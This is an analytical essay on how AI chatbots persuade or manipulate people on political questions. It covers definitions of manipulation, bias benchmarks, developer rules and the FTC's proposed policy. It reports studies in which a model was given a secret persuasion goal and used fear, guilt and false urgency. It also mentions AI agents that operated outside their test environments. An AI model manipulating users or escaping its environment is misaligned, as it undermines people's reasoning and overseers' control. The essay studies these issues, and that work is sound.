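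Some philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this definition would cover subliminal advertising, if it worked as people imagine, but none of Irving's ten tactics. When Irving makes Tonya feel guilty, for example, she is still thinking, though badly.

Robert Noggle proposed a more promising version in 1996. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, which criticises it, this account defines manipulation as trying to make someone violate what the manipulator thinks are the norms of belief, desire or emotion. Irving manipulates Tonya, for example, if he tries to make her more afraid than he thinks the danger justifies. Because the standard is the manipulator's own, the account protects sincere speakers. A company that believed the tariff would close the washing-machine factory would not be manipulating the user by frightening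 her about it. To punish the fear appeal, an official would have to show what the company believed.

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, apply similar ideas to AI. They distinguish two kinds of output likely to change what people believe or do. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage people's ability to make their own decisions well. The researchers admit that the two are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and also shame a client about his body.

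By these definitions, the recommendation is rational persuasion and the false figure misrepresents information. The fear appeal is again hard to classify. El-Sayed and colleagues define fearmongering as exaggerating or inventing dangers, so an official would have to decide how likely the user is to lose her job, which is what the minister and the minister's critics disagree about.

The same difficulty arises with a famous American campaign advertisement from 1964. It showed a small girl counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion and hinted that Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, might start a nuclear war. Noggle (2021) observes in *Manipulation in Politics* that people often treat the advertisement as a model case of manipulation, though it is hard to say what was deceptive about it. Whether it exaggerated the danger depends on how dangerous Goldwater was, and voters were choosing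 partly on that question.

Researchers can avoid some of these judgements by counting particular tactics. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers gave the model a secret goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one version they also told it to use manipulative tactics, and in the other they told it not to deceive anyone. A second AI model checked Gemini's replies about public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for such tactics, and in 8.8% when they did not.

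The two versions did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's policy opinions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, although this is only a correlation. A rule against emotional tactics might therefore miss much of the persuasion here too.

The amount of manipulation found in Akbulut and colleagues' experiment also depends on the definition. The model had a secret goal in both versions, so it was attempting manipulation throughout if that means steering people toward a hidden objective. If manipulation is instead measured by counting manipulative tactics, about one reply in eleven was manipulative when the model had no instruction to use them.

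### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own proposal is that one person manipulates another by trying to get them to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method reveals any reasons they have to do so. He first called this "careless" influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that the word wrongly suggested laziness, when manipulators often plan with great care, and he now calls it indifference. He does not think it is always wrong, since parents often have to influence small children this way.

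This account handles the father's guilt trip easily, because it doesn't depend on whether the daughter notices. But it gives a strange result for accurate answers. Suppose two companies' chatbots give users the same summary. One company chose the format to show users the reasons on each side. The other tried several formats and kept this one because it turned the most people against the tariff. On Klenk's account, the second company is manipulating its users, even though every sentence is true and useful. Choosing each reply by its predicted persuasiveness, as in the *Science* experiments, is a clear case of this indifference.

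An official using Klenk's test must decide why a company chose its method, which the AI's answer alone does not show. Requiring evidence from the company's records protects accurate answers fairly well. If the law lets officials infer the motive from the answer's effect, they can call any persuasive answer they dislike manipulative.

### Harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harm from the process of persuasion and harm from its outcome. Manipulation causes process harm by interfering with a person's ability to make up her own mind, even if it fails to change her opinion. Outcome harm comes from what the person then believes or does. Fair persuasion can also cause outcome harm, as in their example of someone who is persuaded to give a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

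The user might follow the chatbot's honest recommendation and vote against the tariff, and the steel mills might then close. Under a rule that prohibits influence with harmful outcomes, an official has to decide whether defeating the tariff was harmful, which depends on whether the tariff was good policy. Of all the tests, this one gives the minister's officials the most direct way to penalize the recommendation, or even the summary.

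Researchers have tried to measure harm indirectly, by comparing how people change with an AI system to how they would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues consider people who would have moved left or right, or become more polarised, even without the system. Someone must still decide whether that original path was better. They conclude that separating harmful changes of belief from harmless ones will be "politically fraught" in realistic settings. The European Union's ban nevertheless makes significant harm one of its conditions.

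El-Sayed and colleagues prefer to focus on process harm, partly because people agree more about it. An official using this test doesn't have to decide whether a tariff is good, for example, but must still decide whether an AI's answer about it interfered with someone's reasoning. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, and that researchers must provide evidence of any loss of autonomy.

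### How the five answers fare

The table applies each test to the five answers. "Motive" means the result depends on why the company or its chatbot produced the answer, and "policy" means it depends on whether the tariff is a good idea.

| Test | Summary | Recommendation | One-sided answer | False figure | Fear appeal | An official must decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | What is true |
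| Hidden influence | Passes | Passes | Fails if deliberate | Fails if deliberate | Fails if she does not see the tactic | What she could know, and motive |
| Damage to reasoning | Passes | Passes | Disputed | Fails | Fails if it exaggerates the danger | What is relevant, and how real the danger is |
| Indifference to reasons | Motive | Motive | Motive | Motive | Motive | Why the company chose the method |
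| Intent or incentive | Motive | Motive | Motive | Motive | Motive | What the model, its training or its developer aimed at |
| Harmful outcome | Policy | Policy | Policy | Policy | Policy | Whether the effect was bad |

Under the first three tests, a fair official can clear the summary and the recommendation by reading them, but under the others, the wording alone is not enough to clear even the summary. That is less worrying for tests of motive, since an official can be required to produce documents, but no document can show whether the country should want a steel tariff.

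### Selective emphasis

The one-sided answer is the hardest of the five to regulate and probably the most important in practice, since chatbots seem to persuade mainly by supplying facts. Many definitions of manipulation cover the selection of facts. The political theorist Keith Dowding, whom Noggle quotes, says the form of manipulation most discussed in the literature is restricting or affecting the information people receive. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), a study of how AI models behave under different pressures, includes withholding information in ways that undermine informed decisions. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking as a way to influence a choice, because it can draw attention away from more important facts.

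Akbulut and colleagues did not include cherry-picking among their eight tactics. Instead of talking to an AI, their comparison group read six cards that argued for only one side of a policy. If selecting facts from one side is manipulation, they compared the chatbot with another form of manipulation.

Suppose a law prohibits chatbots from "omitting relevant information" in political answers. The law names no party, but an official must decide what is relevant. The one-sided answer omits the new jobs at the steel mills, while the summary omits the tariff's revenue, possible retaliation by other countries and the pollution from foreign mills. A short answer cannot include everything. The minister's official could use the law to punish the summary for leaving out the revenue, and after the next election a new official could use the same law to punish it for leaving out retaliation.

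Requiring equal space for each side would not solve this. Four of the five studies expect household costs to rise, and a chatbot that gave the fifth as much space as the other four together would mislead the user about the evidence. An official must judge how good the evidence is before deciding how much space each side deserves.

Selecting facts can be manipulation even though every answer has to select some. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about nudges, small changes in how people see their options. Passengers on a crowded subway can't avoid bumping into one another, but this doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps his rival for a job out of the door as it closes. Likewise, a company that deliberately selects facts to defeat the tariff is doing something different from one that merely has to keep its answers short. The argument is sound, but it makes the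 company's motive decisive, which its answers may not reveal.

A narrower rule could cover only omissions that make a stated fact misleading. A user who reads that four studies predict higher costs will probably assume that no study predicts otherwise, and an official can check the published research to see whether that is true. Leaving out the wartime argument does not make any stated fact misleading. To decide whether it belonged in the answer, an official would have to weigh national defence against household prices, which is a political choice.

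Even this rule requires some judgement. If the fifth study were badly flawed, leaving it out might be sensible, but an official who favoured the tariff might insist the study was sound. The rule would also let a company present true arguments against the tariff and omit every argument for it, so long as no single statement misled the user. It would also need an exception for users who ask for a one-sided case, such as a student preparing for a debate.

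### Whose intent?

If a newspaper columnist wrongly wrote that the tariff would cost $1,200 a year, readers would want to know whether she had lied or made a mistake. That question is much harder to answer about a language model, because people disagree about whether models have beliefs and intentions in the human sense. A regulator can't wait for philosophers to settle that disagreement.

Some researchers define intent by what a system does. Franklin and colleagues use Henry Ashton's definition, under which an AI system intends a result if it could have acted differently, can recognise when the result happens, predicts that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

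The steel-tariff chatbot could certainly have written a different answer. It might detect that it had changed the user's mind if she told it so, but it would never see her vote. It would be difficult to establish whether it predicted the change, because that requires knowing how the model represents the world, and Carroll and colleagues note that researchers cannot readily determine this. It is also unclear how defeating a tariff would serve any goal of the chatbot's, unless its training rewarded something similar. An official who applied the test strictly would therefore rarely find intent, but a hostile official could find it by assuming that the conditions nobody can check were met.

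Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives investigators something to examine. *CogManip* (2026), a test for manipulation in long conversations, counts a reply as fabrication if the model's reasoning contains no solid evidence or source for a claim but its reply supports the claim with specific false data. If the chatbot's reasoning showed that it had no figure to rely on and it then told the user $1,200, the answer would look more like fabrication than a slip. But the written reasoning may leave out what produced the answer, and an outside regulator may not have access to that reasoning.

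An official also cannot safely infer intent from a model's general character. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* found that models have no stable tendency to manipulate. The rewards for manipulating and the user's tolerance of it mattered most when the task gave models an incentive to misrepresent what they would do, while the difficulty of manipulating mattered most when the incentive was to distort facts. A model that manipulates in a simulated negotiation may not do so when someone asks it about steel.

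Investigators could instead look for an incentive to influence people in the model's training. If human raters preferred answers that made them angry about tariffs, the model might learn to produce such answers without anyone planning it. Investigators can check the training records for this without a theory of the model's mind. However, Carroll and colleagues point out that a system may never act on an incentive, and that it can learn to manipulate without one by imitating manipulative text. Some incentives to influence people are also harmless, such as when software is trained to choose exercises that help students learn mathematics. Since developers commonly train chatbots to win people's approval, an official with a loose incentive test could investigate almost any developer.

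The developer's intent is a better substitute in many cases. A developer's employees write instructions, send emails and can testify. If they write a system prompt instructing the chatbot to argue against the tariff and conceal that it is doing so, an official can establish the developer's intent without determining the model's intent or whether the tariff would work. Carroll and colleagues likewise stress that speaking of a system's intent does not relieve its designers of responsibility.

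But a rule that depends on an explicit instruction would be easy to avoid. A company could train its chatbot to maximise the number of users who turn against the tariff without ever telling it what to say. Klenk's idea of indifference is useful here. *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online* (Klenk, 2020) argues that some newsfeed algorithms manipulate people because their influence isn't meant to reveal users' reasons. A law could apply this idea to any company that secretly trains a chatbot to change political opinions, whatever methods the chatbot learns. Carroll and colleagues report that market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but need not be in Britain, so financial law offers precedents for rules with and without an intent requirement.

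Officials could still abuse a test of the developer's intent. They might treat an executive's donations to the opposition as proof that the company wanted to defeat the tariff, or read an instruction to "follow the evidence" as a coded order to criticise the government. Legislators can reduce this danger by requiring evidence, such as an instruction or a training target, that the company had a specific political objective, and evidence that it concealed that objective. This would protect a company that openly built a free-trade chatbot, as well as one whose neutral chatbot concluded that the tariff was a bad idea.

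Such a rule would not cover political slant that nobody chose. If the chatbot learned from its training text to exaggerate the cost of tariffs, and the company neither wanted this nor knew about it, the $1,200 figure would be an error that the company should correct, but the company would not have manipulated anyone.

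## Writing and checking rules for answers to policy questions

A company needs a standard for how its chatbot should answer before it can correct an unintended slant, and so does a regulator who wants to require the correction. AI developers have written standards for their own models, and researchers have built tests that compare how a model treats each political side.

### Why policy questions resist a written rule

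Suppose a user asks whether her country should raise its minimum wage from $12 to $18 an hour. Part of the answer is fact, such as how many people now earn less than $18. Part is forecast, such as how many jobs employers would cut. The rest depends on values, such as whether a raise for two million people is worth the loss of 50,000 jobs, which voters may disagree about. A sensible rule might require the AI to state the facts accurately, be honest about how uncertain the forecasts are, and give no opinion on the values.

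But experts disagree about which part is which. An economist who trusts studies that compare neighbouring towns may regard small job losses as an established fact. A colleague who thinks these studies miss the businesses that never opened will call the same claim a guess. "Fifty thousand jobs is a small loss" contains a judgement about what matters, even though it sounds like a statement about numbers.

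People sometimes disagree about whether a question is one of fact or of values. Many opponents of abortion think biology settles when a human life begins, while many supporters of abortion rights think the question is moral and biology can't settle it. A chatbot that treats the question as one of values takes a side in that disagreement.

An official who sorts the questions therefore has a lot of power over the answers. The minister in the steel-tariff example would benefit if officials classed "prices would probably rise" as an opinion, because a rule against opinions would then forbid an accurate forecast. A government would benefit just as much from classing a value judgement as a fact, since it could then punish disagreement as error.

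### What developers tell their models

The Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published in October treats factual and moral questions differently. A model should answer factual questions from reliable evidence, emphasising "positions with the strongest scientific support". On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the laws and the range of views without taking a stance, though it should say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. It must not "steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own", including through selective emphasis or by refusing to discuss controversial topics. If a user asks for a one-sided argument, the model should usually write it.

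The document's approved sample answer to "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" is that higher taxes can bring in significant revenue but could discourage investment, and that the decision involves balancing several goals. This is reasonable, but the answer doesn't estimate how much revenue the taxes would raise or how much investment they would discourage, which is where evidence would help a voter most. A model can easily obey a rule against taking sides by treating the factual part of a policy question as opinion too.

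Another instruction is to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence can conflict, for example when half the public holds a belief that nearly all the research contradicts. A thoughtful employee could probably work with this instruction, but an official enforcing it could apply whichever criterion suited the government.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models, to a constitution, which needs later rulings for cases its writers didn't foresee. It describes objectivity as a default that users and developers can override, but only with explicit instructions. OpenAI also promises never to use system messages in ChatGPT "to intentionally compromise objectivity". Businesses that build products on its models have more freedom. In one of the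 Model Spec's examples, a business tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction.

The rules also change. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in December 2025 and again in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The August revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which are common in political questions.

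In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic compares Claude's role to that of a judge or civil servant who serves people of every political persuasion. Anthropic wants Claude to hold back its own opinions where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous, but to speak plainly where the evidence is clear and to avoid false balance.

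Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives more specific instructions. Claude should not offer "unsolicited political opinions", should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and should be able to describe each side's views in a way that side would recognise. Anthropic has also trained its models on a set of character traits, one of which is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. This trait conflicts with accuracy whenever one party denies a well-established fact, because a correct answer will sound like the other party's.

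xAI publishes the system prompts for Grok, and its changes to them have attracted attention. In July 2025, a prompt said that Grok's answers "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", so long as they were well substantiated. xAI removed the line within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages. Another instruction from that month told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy.

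All three companies tell their models to follow the evidence, but none offers a test for when the evidence is clear enough that a model should stop giving a balanced answer. They leave that judgment to the model. If lawmakers copied the companies' wording, an official would have to make it.

Models also don't always follow the rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers. In its main comparison, the same model gave the answers and judged whether they complied with its developer's rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79% compliance, with lower scores on some important rules, including the one about avoiding political manipulation.

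### Measuring slant with paired prompts

Anthropic's test uses paired prompts, such as a request for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and a request for one defending Republican healthcare policy. The November 2025 version contains 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Some prompts are requests for essays, stories or jokes, while others are requests for an opinion or an evaluation of evidence.

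Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded each pair of answers for even-handedness, meaning whether both were helpful and similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The grader separately recorded whether the answers acknowledged opposing views and whether the tested model refused.

The even-handedness scores were 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic considers the top four scores similar. Claude, Grok and Llama had their usual system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini had none, so the comparison was not perfectly equal. Anthropic has found that system prompts can noticeably change the result.

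Claude might favour Claude's answers when it grades them. When Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of the same answers, the two graders agreed on 92% of them, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. This shows that another company's model applies the instructions in much the same way, but models trained on similar text could share blind spots.

In April 2026, before the US midterms, Anthropic repeated its aim of giving comprehensive, accurate and balanced answers on politics in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). Anthropic had released its test publicly, so other researchers could run it on newer models. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) report scores of 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 90% for both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and 53% for Grok 4.3. An earlier Grok had scored near the top six months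 before, although the two tests also differed in set-up. A regulator who certified a chatbot would have to repeat the certification for every new version.

### Measuring slant in single answers

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, and does not compare two answers. The five questions range from a charged liberal version to a charged conservative one. On immigration, for example, the liberal version asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization", and the conservative version says the country is "being invaded".

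GPT-5 then graded each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more bias. It looked for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political language, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side when the user had not asked for that, and refusing without a good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models showed little bias on neutral questions and more on charged ones, and charged liberal questions affected them more than charged conservative ones.

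The company also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. Because most answers have nothing to do with politics, the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in a hundred were political, for example, the estimate would allow almost 1% of political answers to be biased.

A single-answer test can detect faults that paired prompts miss. A chatbot that flatters liberals and conservatives equally may look even-handed in a comparison, but OpenAI's grader would penalise both answers. The disadvantage is that the grader needs a standard for what counts as an objective answer. OpenAI set that standard by writing reference answers based on its own Model Spec, and even these did not get the perfect score of zero.

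### Asking people instead

For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to compare 24 models' answers to 30 political questions and say which way the answers leaned. Republicans and Democrats both saw most of the models as leaning left on average, though Republicans saw a stronger lean. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people saw less slant.

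This is useful evidence because Democrats as well as Republicans saw a left-wing lean, so the finding can't be put down to the Republicans' own politics. The raters were also people, not a company's model.

But the raters judged how answers seemed, not whether they were right, and public perceptions can change even when the answers don't. If a law penalised companies whose chatbots the public saw as slanted, a politician could raise a company's risk of a penalty by repeatedly calling its chatbot partisan.

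### The sources a chatbot cites

Tests of a model's wording can miss slant that comes from the web pages it reads. OpenAI left web search out of its evaluation because separate systems choose the sources. In September 2026, two analysts at NewsGuard, which rates news sites, reported on this problem in Politico magazine. They focused on "pink slime" sites, which are partisan websites that present themselves as independent local news.

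Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes at length from an article about a NewsGuard test of seven chatbots. NewsGuard chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites, then asked the chatbots 168 questions about candidates and issues that these sites had recently covered. The chatbots cited at least one of the sites in 48.2% of answers, ranging from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. Only one answer mentioned that the source was partisan.

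These figures show that the chatbots rarely warned users when relying on one of the sites. NewsGuard chose questions about subjects the sites had covered, so the figures don't show how often voters encounter such sites in ordinary use.

The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The analysts thought the main reason might be that the progressive sites publish far more often, but a regulator might take the difference as proof of political bias at the AI companies. A chatbot that retrieves what is available will cite more pages from whichever side publishes more, so a campaign can get cited more by publishing more pages.

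### Training a model to treat both sides alike

The most ambitious attempt to correct slant comes from Phan and colleagues, mainly at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. They define manipulation as unequal treatment of comparable topics from the left and the right. They list 38 techniques in seven categories, including citing facts selectively, using loaded words, quoting only one side's experts and demanding more proof from one side than the other.

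In the main example, GPT-5.5 received matching requests to criticise Christianity and Islam. For Christianity, it listed harms under ten headings. For Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and instead offered criticism of particular laws and movements. Either answer might be defensible alone, and the unequal treatment becomes visible only when someone compares them.

This definition is much broader than the ones philosophers use, because it requires neither a hidden aim nor any effect on the user's reasoning. The researchers' test measures something closer to slant, and a company could fail it without having steered its model.

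The test uses 50 pairs, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. The researchers asked each model to describe both members of a pair as good, bad, right and wrong, using five forms of request, for a total of 1,000 comparisons. One AI judge scored whether the model's wording and framing favoured either side. Another scored how helpful each answer was. The second score matters because a model could be perfectly balanced by evading every request equally.

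The table shows the results beside the same models' scores on Anthropic's test. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Model | Anthropic's even-handedness test | Balanced framing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91 | 40.5 | 72.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90 | 39.3 | 64.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90 | 38.0 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82 | 33.2 | 78.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 53 | 25.2 | 71.5 |
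| Qwen3-14B before training | 82 | 20.9 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 98 | 61.5 | 95.1 |

The last two rows show the effect of the researchers' training method on Qwen3-14B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The method uses about 1,000 requests on subjects from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. Half ask how good or bad something is and train the model to give a full answer whichever side the request favours. The other half ask the model to describe a topic and train it to use balanced wording.

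For each topic in the second half, Gemini first wrote two sample answers. It wrote one as a secret left-wing activist who wanted to appear neutral, and the other as a secret right-wing activist. An AI judge then placed each of Qwen's answers on a scale from 1, close to the left-wing sample, to 5, close to the right-wing one. The model received most credit for landing in the middle:

reward = balance × helpfulness

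An answer in the middle gets 4 for balance, and one at either end gets 1. A helpful answer gets 3 for helpfulness, an evasive one gets 1 and a useless one gets 0. Multiplying the two scores gives 12 for a balanced and helpful answer, 4 for a balanced but evasive one, 3 for a helpful one that leans heavily to one side, and 0 for a useless one, however balanced it is. Over many rounds, the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

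The method nearly doubled the model's score on the researchers' measure of helpfulness, and the model's refusals on Anthropic's test fell from 4% to zero. A system prompt worked less well. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website, the model's balance score rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

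However, "helpful" here mostly means arguing for whatever the user asked. The judge subtracts marks for heavy hedging and long counterarguments, and gives credit for persuasiveness, including appeals to the reader's hopes and fears. Akbulut and colleagues counted appeals to fear as a manipulation tactic, so a model could score well by appealing to fear equally on both sides. The scores cover only political requests, so they don't show whether the training made the model worse at anything else.

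The training changed the model's policy preferences as well as its wording. When the researchers asked it to choose between policies, its score moved toward the centre, from −8.1 to −5.0, on a scale where simulated versions of Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump scored −11.4 and +9.7. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus position, and suggest that developers might aim for the views of a citizens' assembly instead. They also warn that the model will learn a skewed idea of balance if the two sample answers are lopsided.

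The pairs have a similar problem. The researchers match Karl Marx with Adam Smith, and the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker with the white nationalist Nick Fuentes. People who think one member of a pair deserves more criticism than the other will not accept that equal treatment is fair. Researchers have to choose some pairs, but in a legal test the choice would partly determine which companies broke the law.

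### An illustration: 100 paired prompts

All these tests reward some form of equal treatment, which can conflict with accuracy. For example, a regulator might have 100 paired prompts. In 80 pairs, the two sides differ over values, such as whether liberty matters more than equality. In the other 20, they differ over a fact, and the evidence strongly favors one side. In one of these 20 pairs, the first prompt is a request for the evidence that humans are the main cause of recent global warming, and the second is a request for the evidence that they are not.

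A chatbot gets one point for each pair in which its two answers are equally favourable and equally well supported. Three chatbots take the test:

| Chatbot | Value pairs treated equally | Factual pairs treated equally | Symmetry score | Factual pairs answered accurately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 20 of 20 |
| Flattened | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 0 of 20 |
| Mixed | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80% | 10 of 20 |

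The accurate chatbot is perfectly fair about values but loses all 20 factual points, because it reports strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for the other. To reach 100%, it would have to understate the evidence for true claims or overstate it for false ones. Refusing both requests would also be symmetrical, but users would not get the true answer. If the law set a pass mark of 90%, the company would have to distort at least ten answers to comply.

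The mixed chatbot favours one side on ten questions of values and misreports the evidence on ten questions of fact, yet it gets the same score as the accurate chatbot, so the regulator can't use the score to tell them apart.

A better test would score the 80 value pairs for symmetry and the 20 factual pairs for accuracy, which would give the accurate chatbot full marks on both. But the scores would depend on how someone sorted the pairs. If an official who disliked the evidence on climate change moved ten climate pairs from the factual group to the values group, the accurate chatbot would treat only 80 of the 90 pairs in that group symmetrically, and its symmetry score would fall to 89%.

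The real tests force this choice only when a request is about the evidence itself. A model can write equally good essays for and against a tax without lying in either. But Anthropic's test also includes requests to evaluate evidence, and its graders look for evidence of similar strength on both sides. Phan and colleagues list false balance as a form of manipulation, so their AI judge should in principle not penalize a difference that the evidence justifies. The judge must then decide what the evidence justifies, which is already in dispute.

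Phan and colleagues also mention earlier research in which training models to be truthful made them lean left, and they take this as a reason to correct the lean afterwards. The correction could make a model more accurate if the truthfulness training used a skewed selection of facts, but it would make the model less accurate if the lean arose because more of the disputed facts favoured the left. A symmetry score does not distinguish these cases.

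### Is approximate neutrality enough?

Fisher, Appel, Park and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It* that no model can be fully neutral. People disagree about what neutrality is, and training data, system design and users' behaviour all introduce some lean. But Fisher and colleagues think neutrality can be a matter of degree. Developers can get closer to it by, for example, having a model present several reasonable views or being open about its lean. Society can get closer by having a variety of models.

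People can identify many failures of neutrality without agreeing on what a perfectly neutral answer would be. If a chatbot writes a campaign speech for one party and refuses to write one for the other, people can agree that equal help would be more neutral. Paired prompts are most convincing in cases like this. On the hardest questions, such as abortion, people who disagree about what a neutral answer would be may also disagree about which of two answers is closer to it.

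A more serious objection is that neutrality is the wrong goal when the facts are known. Fisher and colleagues' approach can accommodate this if "reasonable" views exclude claims that the evidence has refuted. But the views presented would then depend largely on the definition of "reasonable," which a government would like to control.

Relying on a variety of models avoids that difficulty, because no official has to decide which one is neutral. It works less well when one chatbot has far more users than its rivals, as ChatGPT does.

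I think approximate neutrality is a good goal for a developer but a poor legal duty. A developer can keep improving its model indefinitely, but a company facing a fine needs to know when it has done enough, and "as neutral as possible" sets no threshold.

### What a measurement could prove in court

Suppose an agency runs 1,000 paired prompts on a chatbot and finds that it helps one party's supporters better in 150 pairs and the other's in 50. The agency can repeat the test to show that the difference is not just chance. If the company had advertised that its chatbot helps both parties equally, the results would be good evidence that the advertisement was false.

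The company's lawyers would probably reply with a different test. GPT-5.5 gets 90% on Anthropic's test and 38% for balanced framing on the one by Phan and colleagues, so either side could find a number to support its case. Scores can also depend on the wording of the request. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 71% for balanced framing when the request began with "Argue that" and 18% when it began with "Tell me how". The choice of judge can matter too. When Phan and colleagues compared six commercial models using four AI judges, GPT-5.5 had the best combined score when it was the judge, but came fourth with each of the others. The leading scores were close together, but a small difference could still decide who passes. A fair law would therefore have to fix the prompts, the judge and the pass mark before anyone knew which companies would fail.

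Even a well-designed test would not show why the chatbot treated the parties differently, so the agency would still need the company's records to prove deliberate steering.

The test also would not show which answer was wrong. GPT-5.5's answers about Christianity and Islam were unequal, but the company could make them equal with harsher criticism of Islam, gentler criticism of Christianity, or a refusal of both requests. If an agency ordered only equal treatment, the company would make that choice, and it might well choose to refuse. If the agency specified the change, a government official would be deciding how harshly a chatbot may criticise a religion.

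## Hidden steering as consumer deception in the United States

A consumer agency can avoid such choices by judging only what a company told its customers. When a company sells a chatbot as impartial but secretly trains it to favour one party, the agency can punish the false description without judging the party. The FTC's proposal of July 1, 2026 starts from this idea. But the FTC also assumes that customers expect accuracy from every chatbot, and officials who enforce that expectation have to decide which answers are accurate.

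### The deception test

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans businesses from deceiving consumers or treating them unfairly. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably and if it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect which product the consumer chooses or how the consumer uses it.

A representation may be express, as when the company DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer". The FTC could then ask what evidence the company had that its chatbot could do a lawyer's work. Implied claims require more proof. Sayyed (2026), who directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, explains in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* that the FTC may rely on its own reading only if the implied claim is reasonably clear from the advertisement.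 Otherwise it needs outside evidence, such as a survey, of how customers understood the advertisement.

A seller can also deceive customers by saying nothing, but the FTC has sometimes refused to guess what customers believed. In a 1976 case that Sayyed cites, it dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska because nobody had shown that buyers thought Alaska Natives had made them by hand.

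The FTC does not have to find a customer whom the company fooled, as the media-policy group Free Press (2026) notes. But it generally ignores puffery, which means boasts that ordinary people don't take literally, such as "the best coffee in town".

The FTC presumes that express claims are material, meaning that they matter to customers, since companies seldom pay to advertise things customers don't care about. It presumes the same of claims about health, safety or how well a product works. It has promised to take "special caution" with other implied claims.

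An official only has to prove that the company misdescribed the chatbot in a way that would matter to someone deciding whether to use it. The company's motive is irrelevant, and the official does not have to prove that the chatbot changed anyone's mind.

### How the proposal came about

The proposal stems from President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, which aims mainly to limit state AI laws. The order directed the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies when a state law requires changes to what the order calls the "truthful outputs of AI models". When the FTC (2026) announced its draft, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, asked the public about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". Ferguson and the only other commissioner, also a Republican, voted to publish the draft. Trump had dismissed the agency's two Democratic members in March 2025.

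The comment period for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on July 31. At the end of August, the official record still listed the statement as proposed, with no effective date, and the FTC appears to have published no final version since. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan reported in October 2026 that the FTC was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that tests AI models, after AI agents had operated outside their test environments.

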